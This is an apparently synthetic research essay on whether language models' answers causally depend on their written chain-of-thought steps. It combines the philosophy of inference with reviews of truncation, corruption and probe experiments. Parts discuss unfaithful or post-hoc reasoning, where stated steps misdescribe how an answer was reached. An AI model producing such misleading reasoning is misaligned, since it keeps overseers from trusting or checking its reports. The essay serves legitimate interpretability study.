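# Counterfactual dependence of answers on stated steps as a criterion for machine reasoning

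## The causal condition on reasoning and how it applies to written steps

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When asked a question, it often writes out intermediate steps before answering, either because the user asked for them or because its developers trained it to. Researchers call these steps a *chain of thought*. Models tend to do better on hard questions when they write one. The steps also read much like a person working something out, which raises a question philosophers have long asked about people, namely when moving from some thoughts to a further thought counts as reasoning. Most philosophers include a causal condition in their answer. Someone who reasons to a conclusion accepts it because of the premises, so the premises must have helped cause that acceptance. This is difficult to check in a person but looks easy in a model, because an experimenter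 can delete or rewrite a step and see whether the answer changes.

For example, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked a model what percentage of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The options were (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%. The model restated the two given percentages, calculated that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and wrote that the correct choice is D. When the researchers then asked for a single final answer, it gave D.

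### Arguments and inferences

The model's four statements form an argument, a set of sentences in which some are premises and one is the conclusion. Anyone can check whether an argument is valid without knowing how it was produced. *Inference* here means a psychological transition from accepting the premises to accepting the conclusion. The philosopher Boghossian (2019) draws this distinction in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, and he wants an account of inference that covers bad inferences as well as good ones. So a model that prints a valid argument may or may not have inferred anything, and checking the arithmetic again won't settle which.

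Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. They also know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so they conclude that the streets are wet. Under the *causal condition*, this is an inference only if accepting the premises produces or sustains accepting the conclusion. It isn't enough for the conclusion to come after the premises, since thoughts often follow one another with no inference between them. By 2019, Boghossian was describing the need for a causal link as something everyone agrees on.

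A causal link between two thoughts isn't enough to make one an inference from the other, though. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, and does so because of its content, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. Philosophers also discuss deviant causal chains, in which a cause produces a belief by some abnormal route. Requiring that the premise really support the conclusion doesn't solve the problem, because bad reasoning is still reasoning.

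Boghossian takes the missing ingredient from the logician Gottlob Frege, who defined inferring as judging something to be so because one is "cognisant of other truths" that justify it. Boghossian loosens this definition in two ways. The premises needn't be true, as long as the thinker accepts them. The thinker may also be wrong that they support the conclusion, which Frege's definition rules out because nobody can be *cognisant* of a justification that doesn't exist. Under Boghossian's resulting "taking condition", a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion for that reason. McHugh and Way reject this condition in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016), arguing that it is too demanding for children and animals and threatens a regress of further inferences, but they too assume that in inference some beliefs cause another.

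Boghossian's "everyone" is a slight exaggeration. Inference is a kind of *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Schönherr notes that the causal view of basing is often called the standard account, but it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes the best-known case against it, from Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer finds a complicated proof that his client did not commit a certain murder. The crime is so horrible, and the wish to have caught the killer so strong, that the proof alone can't convince him, and he believes it only because of his faith in tarot cards. Lehrer thought the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because it seems wrong to call the belief knowledge if the cards alone fix it.

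Another rival to the causal account is the dispositional account, which Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*. On this account, a belief is based on a reason just in case the believer would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Experiments that delete a model's stated steps test for nearly the same thing. A philosopher who held this view could treat a changed answer almost directly as a sign of basing, while a causalist would still have to ask how the change came about.

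Applying the causal condition to a language model requires assuming that something in the model can stand in for accepting a premise. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests working with generalized attitudes, in a sense so loose that even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal. This leaves open whether the model has a mind. Boghossian would presumably want more, because his subject is conscious, voluntary thinking for which we can hold a person responsible. A model could fall short of that whatever causes its answers. On the usual view, then, a transition must meet the causal condition to be reasoning, but meeting it may not be enough.

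A legitimate inference can run causally through written text, so the fact that the steps are outside the model is not in itself an obstacle. Some proofs are too long to hold in mind, and the mathematician has to write the lines down and look them over. Boghossian points out that her seeing what is on the page is then part of the explanation of why she believes the theorem, but he doesn't think this changes what the belief rests on. Memory and the written page keep the earlier results available, and the conclusion rests on those results, with no extra premise about what is written on the page.

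### How a model gets from the question to the answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one token to add to the text, and the computation runs again. Given a question *Q*, the procedure draws the steps *S* from the probabilities the model computes given *Q*, and then draws the answer *A* from those it computes given *Q* and *S*. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in this way, added a request for the most likely answer to the end of each, and recorded the probability of every lettered option.

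The steps are in the text when the model answers. Chalmers compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the thinking. The comparison is fair but limited, because the question is also in the text and the model may need nothing else to answer. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. In the Huhulian case, the model might compute 0.24 × 0.3 internally while it processes the question, before writing anything. The steps would then report a result the model already had, and it would answer D with or without them.

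Three arrangements of causes are worth keeping apart:

- A chain, *Q* → *S* → *A*. The question leads to the steps and the steps lead to the answer.
- A common cause, *S* ← *Q* → *A*. The question leads to the steps and, separately, to the answer.
- Both routes together: *Q* → *S* → *A*, with a further arrow from *Q* straight to *A*.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the architecture allows any token to depend on every token before it. It takes an experiment to find out which of these possible dependencies have any influence on a given task.

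The causal condition requires an arrow from *S* to *A*, and a second arrow from *Q* to *A* is compatible with this condition. The plain chain, which researchers often treat as the ideal, therefore seems too strict a standard for what counts as reasoning. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for evaluating chains of thought, models reasoning as a plain chain. Suppose the Huhulian chain had stopped at "7.2%". The model would have to go back to the list of options, which is part of *Q*, to turn that into the letter D. A student sitting an exam does the same, and nobody would say that the student had stopped inferring.

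The common-cause arrangement also doesn't rule out reasoning. If the model did the multiplication internally, that hidden transition might itself be reasoning, though the model would not be reasoning *through the stated steps*.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, made an early attempt to distinguish these arrangements, using four models and six tasks. Of the 24 combinations, they classed 4 as chains, 5 as common causes, 10 as both routes, and 5 as a type where neither of their variables affected the answer. However, their first variable was the wording of the instructions, and they held the question constant. A "chain" in their sense therefore means that rewording the instructions or planting a hint made no significant difference. The question could still have influenced the answer directly.

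### Stating the criterion

Take first a model that always gives its most probable answer, so that the question and the steps between them fix what it will be. Write *A*(*Q*, *S*) for that answer. Then *A* depends on *S*, given *Q*, if there is some alternative text *S*′ such that

*A*(*Q*, *S*′) ≠ *A*(*Q*, *S*).

Read literally, this condition is far too easy to satisfy. If *S*′ is the single sentence "The correct answer is B", most models will probably change their answer to B. Whether a model meets the condition therefore depends on which alternatives are allowed, and the usual experiments differ mainly in which ones they allow.

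One kind of alternative is a shorter text. A researcher can keep the first two Huhulian sentences, delete the multiplication and the answer letter, and make the model answer immediately, which produces a *forced answer*. If the model still gives D, it either calculated 7.2% from 30% and 24% without writing the product down or guessed. Lanham and colleagues tested a cut after each sentence and one before the first, which left only the question.

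Corrupting a step means replacing it with something false. In the Huhulian problem, Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the second sentence and let the model continue from there. It calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, found no such option, and chose C, 4.67%. The answer changed, so by the criterion it depended on that step. But this doesn't show that 6% was a reason to choose C. The researchers describe the model as picking the nearest option in cases like this, but 7.2% is nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cutting steps, which tests whether the model needs them, from corrupting steps, which tests whether wrong steps constrain what follows.

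Rewording a chain, unlike changing its content, should leave the answer the same. Suppose the chain began "Three in ten Huhulians have a television or more, and among those 24% have four or more". A model that works from the content should still arrive at D, and a different answer would suggest that it had relied on something in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues had a model do the rewording without seeing the question. They reworded only the opening part of each chain and let the original model write the rest, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and would still state it after rewording.

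An experimenter who edits a step in the middle of a chain has to decide what happens to the later steps. If the experimenter changes 24% to 20% but keeps the later steps, the text still ends with 7.2% and choice D, so the model could copy the letter. If the model rewrites everything after the edit, the error can carry through the multiplication. The same step may well seem to have no effect on the answer under the first procedure but determine it under the second.

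Most models sample their answers, and then the comparison has to be between probabilities. The answer *a* depends on the steps if, for some allowed *S*′,

P(*a* | *Q*, do(*S*′)) ≠ P(*a* | *Q*, do(*S*)).

The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, indicates an *intervention*, meaning that someone has set the steps from outside in a way that can affect the answer only through the steps. Interventions on people's thoughts are never this clean. A model computes its answer from the text in its context, so a pasted-in step has exactly the effect it would have had if the model had written it. And since each token depends only on the text before it, editing the steps doesn't change the model's processing of the question. However, some models write a long stretch of thinking before the steps they present, and an edit to those steps leaves the thinking in place, which is why Fu and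 colleagues treat the thinking as a separate variable. The edited text may also be something the model would hardly ever have written, in which case the experiment measures its behaviour in an odd situation.

Measuring changes in the answer's probability reveals effects that are missed when we check only whether the answer changes. An edit that lowers the probability of D from 0.95 to 0.55 has a large effect, even though D is still the top answer. The answer may also flip after a very small change, such as a drop from 0.51 to 0.49.

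Sampling also makes a baseline necessary. Suppose that with the steps intact, the model answers D 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. Two runs on the same text will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If an experimenter corrupts a step and finds a different answer in 20% of cases, nearly all of that is noise. The experimenter should compare this rate with the rate of disagreement between runs on the unedited text. Reading the answer probabilities directly, as Lanham and colleagues could, removes the noise at the final token, but not the noise from any steps the model regenerated after the edit. For those steps, the baseline should come from regenerating the same part of the text after the original, uncorrupted step.

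For results over many questions, Bao and colleagues use an average treatment effect, which is mean accuracy with altered steps minus mean accuracy with the original ones. Because this measures only correctness, it misses a switch from one wrong option to another, and a question that the edit fixes cancels one that it breaks. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when a step provides no information about the answer beyond what the rest of the text provides. This measure detects any shift in the answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

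### Dependence, cause, basis and description

People who run or read these experiments often confuse four claims: that the answer depends on the steps, that the steps caused it, that the answer is based on them, and that the steps faithfully describe how the model got there. The experiments test dependence most directly. For example, one dependence claim is that the model would have answered C, or been more likely to, if the figure in the second Huhulian sentence had been 20%. An experimenter can check this by making the change.

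A causal claim is about what actually happened. If a clean intervention on a written step changes the answer, that is good evidence that the step caused the original answer, but an unchanged answer is weaker evidence against this, because another cause may have been enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the written multiplication led the model to answer D, but an internal calculation would have led it there anyway. Deleting the multiplication would leave the answer unchanged, even though the multiplication produced it.

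Basing requires more than dependence and causation. The depressive's thought about suffering depends on his thought about fun and is caused by it, but he doesn't believe there is suffering *for the reason that* he is having fun. Similarly, a model might answer D because of the sentence containing 7.2% without that sentence being its reason for D. Logical support is also different from basing, though the two are easy to confuse because they look alike on the page. The 7.2% figure supports choice D whether or not any model relied on it, so *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures separately how far a model's predictions depend on its earlier steps and which earlier steps would suffice to justify the later ones.

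Lanham and colleagues borrow a definition on which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". By this definition, steps can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on them. For example, a model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally, settle on D, and then write down that multiplication. An answer can also depend on a step that misdescribes where its figure came from. The model might arrive at 7.2% by eliminating the implausible options, write "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072" because such solutions usually look that way, and then take its final answer from the figure it has just written. Chalmers adds that chains of thought are likely to leave out a good deal even where what they contain is accurate. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the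 answer can still be unfaithful, though there are fewer ways for this to happen.

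## Cutting the steps short

The most direct way to test whether an answer depended on the stated steps is to remove some of them. Researchers usually remove steps from the end, which leaves the earlier ones exactly as the model wrote them. Lanham and colleagues called this "early answering", and most later experiments follow their procedure closely.

### The procedure and its score

Suppose a model has written *n* sentences and then given an answer, *A*ₙ. The experimenter keeps the first *k* sentences, adds the usual request for a final answer, and records the forced answer, *A*ₖ. The experimenter repeats this for every *k* from 0 (only the question is left) to *n* − 1 and compares each forced answer with *A*ₙ. Because *A*ₙ is the model's original answer, which may be wrong, a model that gives the same wrong answer at every cut counts as matching at every cut.

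The first two of the four Huhulian sentences only restate figures from the question. A model that has to write the product down should therefore answer D only by luck until the third sentence is included, but a model that can multiply internally should answer D wherever the steps are cut.

For a whole set of questions, the experimenter plots the share of matching answers, *m*ₖ, against the fraction of the chain kept. The curve always ends at 100%, because the last point compares the full chain with itself. The "area over the curve" is the area between the curve and the 100% line. For chains of *n* sentences, with straight lines between the points, it is

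AOCₙ = (1/*n*) Σ ½[(1 − *m*ₖ) + (1 − *m*ₖ₊₁)], summed from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1.

If answers from four-sentence chains matched the original answers 40%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 100% of the time with zero, one, two, three and four sentences kept, the score would be 0.375. Lanham and colleagues averaged the areas for the different chain lengths, weighting each length by how common it was. A score of zero means that no cut changed an answer. Scores can't get near 1 on multiple-choice questions, because a blind guess among five options will match about a fifth of the time.

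Very different patterns can produce the same score. The score would be about 0.5 if every answer settled halfway through its chain, but also if half the answers never changed and the other half changed only at the last sentence. The score therefore describes a model's overall behavior on a task. To judge whether a particular transition was reasoning, we would need the forced answers at each point in that chain.

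Lanham and colleagues tested a model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model had 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was fine-tuned with human feedback to act as an assistant.

| Task | Content | Area over the curve | Accuracy gain from the steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 1.0 |
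| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 0.8 |

On AQuA the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and when the model was forced to answer from a shortened chain, its answer seldom matched the original until the last two sentences of the chain. On the three science tasks the chain changed fewer than 10% of answers. At least for ARC Easy there is a simple explanation, since the model got 96% of the questions right with no chain. A second test, which inserted mistakes into the chains, produced almost the same ranking of tasks.

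Over the eight tasks, the correlation between the score and the gain in accuracy is about 0.7, but this is nearly all due to AQuA, the algebra task. Over the other seven it is about −0.1, so Lanham and colleagues' conclusion that there is little correlation seems right for everything except algebra. On LogiQA the steps changed many answers without improving them on balance, and on HellaSwag they made the answers worse. Neither result counts against the causal condition, because bad reasoning can meet it too.

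### Forced answers from reasoning models

The chains in those experiments averaged four sentences. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write a long stretch of thinking, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. An experimenter can force one of these models to answer early by inserting the marker that normally ends the thinking, followed by the opening words of an answer.

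How often the forced answer changes depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence from several Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. Depending on the model, the answer never changed on 50–68% of multiple-choice questions, 8–31% of questions with a numerical answer, and 87–99% of tasks that involved picking a software tool from a list. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's forced answer, with no thinking, matched its usual answer on 67% of questions. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small Qwen 2.5 models could give the right answer after the first step on under 5% of the grade-school arithmetic problems they eventually solved.

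Forced answers can also change and then change back within a few sentences. In Datta and colleagues' numerical questions, this happened between three and six times in the average trace. A changed answer at a single cut is therefore weak evidence that the sentences after the cut were needed.

When answers do settle, they often settle early. *Settle* (2026) found that in 84–88% of traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the forced answer was correct from some point onward, typically a fifth to a third of the way through. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that wrong answers settle early too, so easy questions that models get right don't fully explain the pattern. In traces that ended correct, about two-thirds of the thinking came after the answer was fixed, compared with 59% in traces that ended wrong.

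Experimenters often cut every trace at the same token counts and plot accuracy among the traces still running. This curve tends to fall after about 2,000 tokens, but it reflects both the effect of further thinking and changes in which traces are being averaged. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated these effects. For one small model, the curve fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces still running at 4,096 had become 8.5 points more accurate over that interval. The curve fell because the easier questions had finished, mostly correctly, and dropped out of the average.

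### Comparing forced answers with the text and the internals

A forced answer shows what the model would say at a given point, but not whether a reader could have guessed that answer from the chain. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a chain, using DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The first was forced answering, and the second was a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations, the internal values it computes for each token. The third was a separate language model that read the partial chain and named the option the text was heading towards, or none if the text gave no clear sign.

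On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the start, and the reader matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and rose together. Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaged the difference in slope between the probe's curve and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With forced answers in place of the probe, the figures were 0.505 and 0.010. The contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS, where the probe's figures were 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

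This measure partly reflects how openly the chain displays an answer. The reader was instructed to be cautious and to name no option when in doubt, which would delay naming one even when the chain contributed to the answer. DeepSeek-R1's forced answers on MMLU are more relevant to counterfactual dependence. They were already accurate at the start, so most of the chain had little left to change.

Two examples show the difference within MMLU. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe gave over 90% probability to the model's final answer throughout. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched at step 38, when the model wrote about how the two versions differ.

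### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence within a single trace at which the answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence *i*, they forced an answer and recorded the probability of its first token, *p*ᵢ, as a measure of the model's confidence. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

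Every trace has a largest increase in confidence, so every trace has a boundary by definition, even if the increase there isn't sharp. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its values with no chain and with the full chain. The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

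When forced to answer before the boundary, the model often made a confident guess that it later abandoned. Traces from gpt-oss-20b with such guesses were more than twice as long as traces without them (688 tokens against 306). Sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. But Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout. The two results are compatible because one compares parts of the same trace and the other compares different questions. Signs of hesitation may show that a question was hard for the model without showing when its answer was settled.

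The boundary can't be used to estimate how often chains matter, because of how Scalena and colleagues selected their traces. They dropped every trace in which the model was already right with no chain, and every trace in which the full chain raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removed the kind of case that dominates Boppana and colleagues' MMLU results, where the model needs only the question. In the remaining traces, the answer depended on the chain as a whole, and the boundary only locates the part that made the difference.

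Scalena and colleagues also corrupted numbers before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. They changed a fixed share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction and then forced an answer. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it, 61% of answers survived with 20% of the numbers corrupted, and 27% survived with 50% corrupted. When they kept the whole chain and corrupted only numbers after the boundary, the figures were 95% and 72%.

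The comparison supports the claim that the early part matters more, but it is uneven. When the researchers corrupted the later part, they left the early part intact, which they already knew was enough. When they corrupted the early part, they also deleted the later part, so the model had no uncorrupted restatement to use. A more even test would corrupt the early part and keep the original ending.

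The 28% of answers that changed in the second condition, which altered half the numbers after the boundary, are at least as informative. Deleting everything after the boundary had changed none of the answers in this condition, so the later steps could affect answers that did not require them. In some cases the model may just have copied an altered number, since AIME answers are whole numbers and the corruption could hit one that stated the answer.

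### What an unchanged or a changed answer shows

If *A*ₖ = *A*ₙ, the question and the first *k* sentences were enough to produce the answer. Those sentences may have added nothing, and the cut at *k* = 0 checks for that. A match also doesn't show that the model would have ignored the later steps, because the cut removed them. *Drop the Act* (2026) similarly distinguishes "temporal faithfulness", which concerns whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, from whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation.

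Having a model rewrite its later steps can show how they affect its answer. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which a small reasoning model already had the correct forced answer, and continued the thinking four times from each. In 348 cases all four continuations kept the answer, and the average loss was 3.6 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, only 48% of the new continuations kept the correct one. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-1.7B. When the model's forced answer was already right before a paragraph of doubt, it was unchanged afterward 97% of the time. Later steps therefore usually leave a correct answer unchanged, but on some problems they regularly overturn it. Truncation can't distinguish a check that finds no mistake from a sentence with no influence,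 because the answer stays the same in both cases.

If cutting the steps short changes the answer, and the change isn't just random variation, then the answer depended on something in the removed part. The change doesn't show what that was, because the cut removes the content of the missing sentences, the computation that goes with the extra tokens, and usually a plain statement of the answer.

Readers can also easily give too much credit to the sentence at which the forced answer changes. In the Huhulian chain, this would probably be the third sentence, which contains the multiplication. But the model may have taken the 24% in that sentence from either the second sentence or the question. Truncation can't distinguish these possibilities because it never removes the second sentence while keeping the third. The commitment boundary can likewise get too much credit, because it may be where several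 earlier steps combine.

### Whether forcing distorts the answer

Forcing an answer removes the later steps and also demands an answer at a point where the model would have gone on thinking. Scalena and colleagues call this demand a "soft intervention" that may push the model to commit when it would have kept deliberating. The demand can affect the answer too, so a cut doesn't isolate the effect of the missing steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls an edit "off-policy" if the model would not plausibly have produced the text itself. The steps that remain after a cut are the model's own, but the model might hardly ever end its thinking after two sentences. These experiments use the same demand at every cut, but this only partly helps, because a demand that is natural at the end of a chain is abrupt near the beginning.

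Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, argue that forcing an answer badly underestimates what a model has worked out, because the model "knows" the answer before it can say it. They kept the first 10% of each Qwen3-32B reasoning trace on MATH-500 and compared a forced answer with eight free continuations. At least six of the eight continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was correct on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50.

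This conclusion doesn't follow, because a free continuation can include all the missing reasoning. A correct continuation shows that the model can solve the problem from that point, which it could perhaps have done from the start. Wang and Zhu's control suggests this on MATH-500, where eight attempts with no prefix did nearly as well as eight continuations, though the prefix helped much more on GPQA-Diamond. Their better evidence comes from changing the wording of the demand for an answer. The gap between continuing and forcing an answer was 39–45 points when the demand opened a box for the final answer, as is usual in mathematics, and 56–94 points with other wordings. Missing steps can't explain that difference, because the same steps were missing each time.

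Zhou and colleagues found another way forced answers mislead. At 90 points where the small model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer instead. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the time when left to continue, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A forced answer can therefore reflect the last thing in the text more than the answer the model would reach if it continued.

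These distortions mostly make answers look more dependent on the missing steps than they are. When an abrupt demand for an answer causes an error, the experimenter may attribute the changed answer to the missing steps. An unchanged answer is harder to explain away, at least when unchanged answers are much more common than guessing would produce. The distortions therefore cast more doubt on claims that later steps were needed than on claims that the early steps were enough.

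Probes partly address this concern, because they read the activations of a model that nobody has interrupted. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on the answers the model actually went on to give, so the labels did not depend on forcing. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's best probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the chain, and it did well from the start, as forced answers did. Forcing therefore did not create the early availability of the answer. For smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe improved as the chain went on while forced answers stayed flat or got worse, which Boppana and colleagues attribute to the unnatural prompt. Scalena and colleagues' probes also find the boundary reliably, but their training labels came from forced answers, so their agreement with forcing is not independent evidence.

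A successful probe doesn't show that the model has already reached an answer. The activations might contain enough information about the question for a classifier to predict the answer before the model has computed it. Boppana and colleagues trained a second probe on random labels, which performed at chance, and took this to show that the real probe was only reading out information. But a probe trained on random labels would perform at chance on new questions no matter how much computation it could do itself.

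*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations before the chain began, then showed that pushing the activations along the probe's direction made the model change its answer. Whatever the probe had found was therefore a cause of the answer. However, the model still wrote a chain after the push, so the push could have changed the answer by changing the steps. In some cases the steps did not support the answer the model then gave, which makes it harder to believe that their content produced the change.

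## Putting errors into the steps

Corrupting a step is more selective than cutting the chain short. The experimenter replaces a step with a false one and checks whether the answer changes. The two steps are similar in length, so the model still has about as much text to work with. The result depends on which error the experimenter picks and on what happens to the later steps.

### The error and the steps after it

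Many experimenters change a number in a step. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, usually moved it up or down by one to three. They checked by hand that the right answer required the original number, since otherwise an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the model had used the step. Lanham and colleagues had a second model write a mistaken version of a sentence. They found the mistake plausible at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of their edits may have been poor tests. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* includes blunter edits that assert a wrong option, such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus".

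These edits test different things. Changing 24% to 20% in the Huhulian problem changes what follows from the steps, and the model has to multiply with the new figure to be misled. A planted answer is easier to follow because the model can just copy it. The answer depends on the text in both cases, but copying is poor evidence of inference.

The experimenter then has to keep, delete or regenerate the later steps. Keeping them isolates the step's *direct effect*, which is its influence on the answer apart from anything that passes through later steps. Regenerating them measures its *total effect*, which includes the influence that passes through them. Write *s*₂ for the second Huhulian sentence, *s*₂′ for the version with 20%, and *r* for the original third and fourth sentences. The first sentence, *s*₁, stays the same throughout. The effects on the probability of answering D are

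direct effect = P(D | *Q*, *s*₁, *s*₂, *r*) − P(D | *Q*, *s*₁, *s*₂′, *r*)

total effect = P(D | *Q*, *s*₁, *s*₂) − P(D | *Q*, *s*₁, *s*₂′)

In the second line, the model writes the rest of the chain itself before it answers.

Suppose the model answers D with probability 0.95 after the original chain and 0.93 when the second sentence has the false figure of 20% but the rest is unchanged. The direct effect is 0.02. Suppose also that when the model rewrites the rest of the chain, it reaches D 90% of the time after the correct sentence and 10% of the time after the false one. The total effect is 0.80.

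Good reasoning would produce a small direct effect here. The 24% should lead to D through the product, and once the model has written 7.2%, it can reach D without using the 24% again. The causal condition doesn't require a direct effect, so the total effect is more relevant for an early step. For the last step, the two effects are the same because there is no later step through which it could influence the answer.

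Keeping the later steps also leaves the model with a contradictory text. The second sentence now gives 20%, but the third still takes 24% of 30%, which matches the question, so a careful reader would use 24%.

If the experimenter deletes the later steps and forces an answer, the model has to do the remaining work internally. A model that can't multiply 0.2 by 0.3 without writing it down would guess after both the altered sentence and the correct one. The test would show no dependence on a step that the model would have used if allowed to continue.

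### The first results

Lanham and colleagues regenerated the later steps, so they measured total effects. They scored the results by area over the curve, as they did for truncation. The scores were 0.52 for AQuA (the algebra task), 0.31 for LogiQA, 0.23 for HellaSwag, 0.21 for MMLU, 0.20 for TruthfulQA, 0.15 for OpenBookQA, 0.11 for ARC Challenge and 0.07 for ARC Easy.

Every score is between 0.05 and 0.11 higher than the truncation score for the same task. Mistakes may mislead a model more than missing steps do, but part of the difference could be noise from the regenerated steps, which isn't subtracted from the scores. The noise is probably worst on AQuA, where the model got only 43% of questions right, and slight on ARC Easy, where it got 96% right. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.52 and 0.07, but it may exaggerate how much the tasks differ in dependence.

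The format of the steps also matters. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model split questions into subquestions. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it asked when each band formed. Corrupting a step changed 9.6% of answers with an ordinary chain of thought and 28.7% when the model wrote subquestions and their answers. The figure rose to 33.6% when the model answered each subquestion in a separate context.

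The version in a single context had a truncation score of 11.7, hardly above the 10.8 for ordinary chains, although corruption changed three times as many answers. The model's answers apparently depended on having the subanswers only slightly more than on having ordinary steps, but the model was far more likely to follow the subanswers when they were wrong.

### Answers that follow the last line

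In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia argues that many corruption tests detect where a chain states its answer and reveal little about which steps help compute it. The main experiments use GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted every step in one third by swapping arithmetic operators, adding one to numbers and exchanging words like "plus" and "minus". The model then gave its answer with the other steps unchanged.

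Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered 97% of the problems correctly when given the intact solution and 6% when given only the question. Its accuracy was 98% with the first third of the solution corrupted, 97% with the middle third corrupted, and 21% with the last third corrupted. The natural interpretation is that the final steps contain the important computation.

Garcia then replaced the answer line with a placeholder sentence, left the other steps unchanged, and ran the test again. The drop from corrupting the last third shrank from 0.76 to 0.04, so most of the ending's apparent importance had come from the answer line, which restated a result. The paper gives the sample size for the 0.76 figure as 100 problems in some places and 300 in others.

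After this change, corrupting the first, middle or last third lowered accuracy by 1.7, 6.3 and 4.0 percentage points, respectively. These drops were small even though the model clearly depended on the solution as a whole, since it could solve hardly any of the problems from the question alone. They were probably small because each third contains enough for the model to get past errors in another. A test that keeps the uncorrupted steps will miss this kind of dependence.

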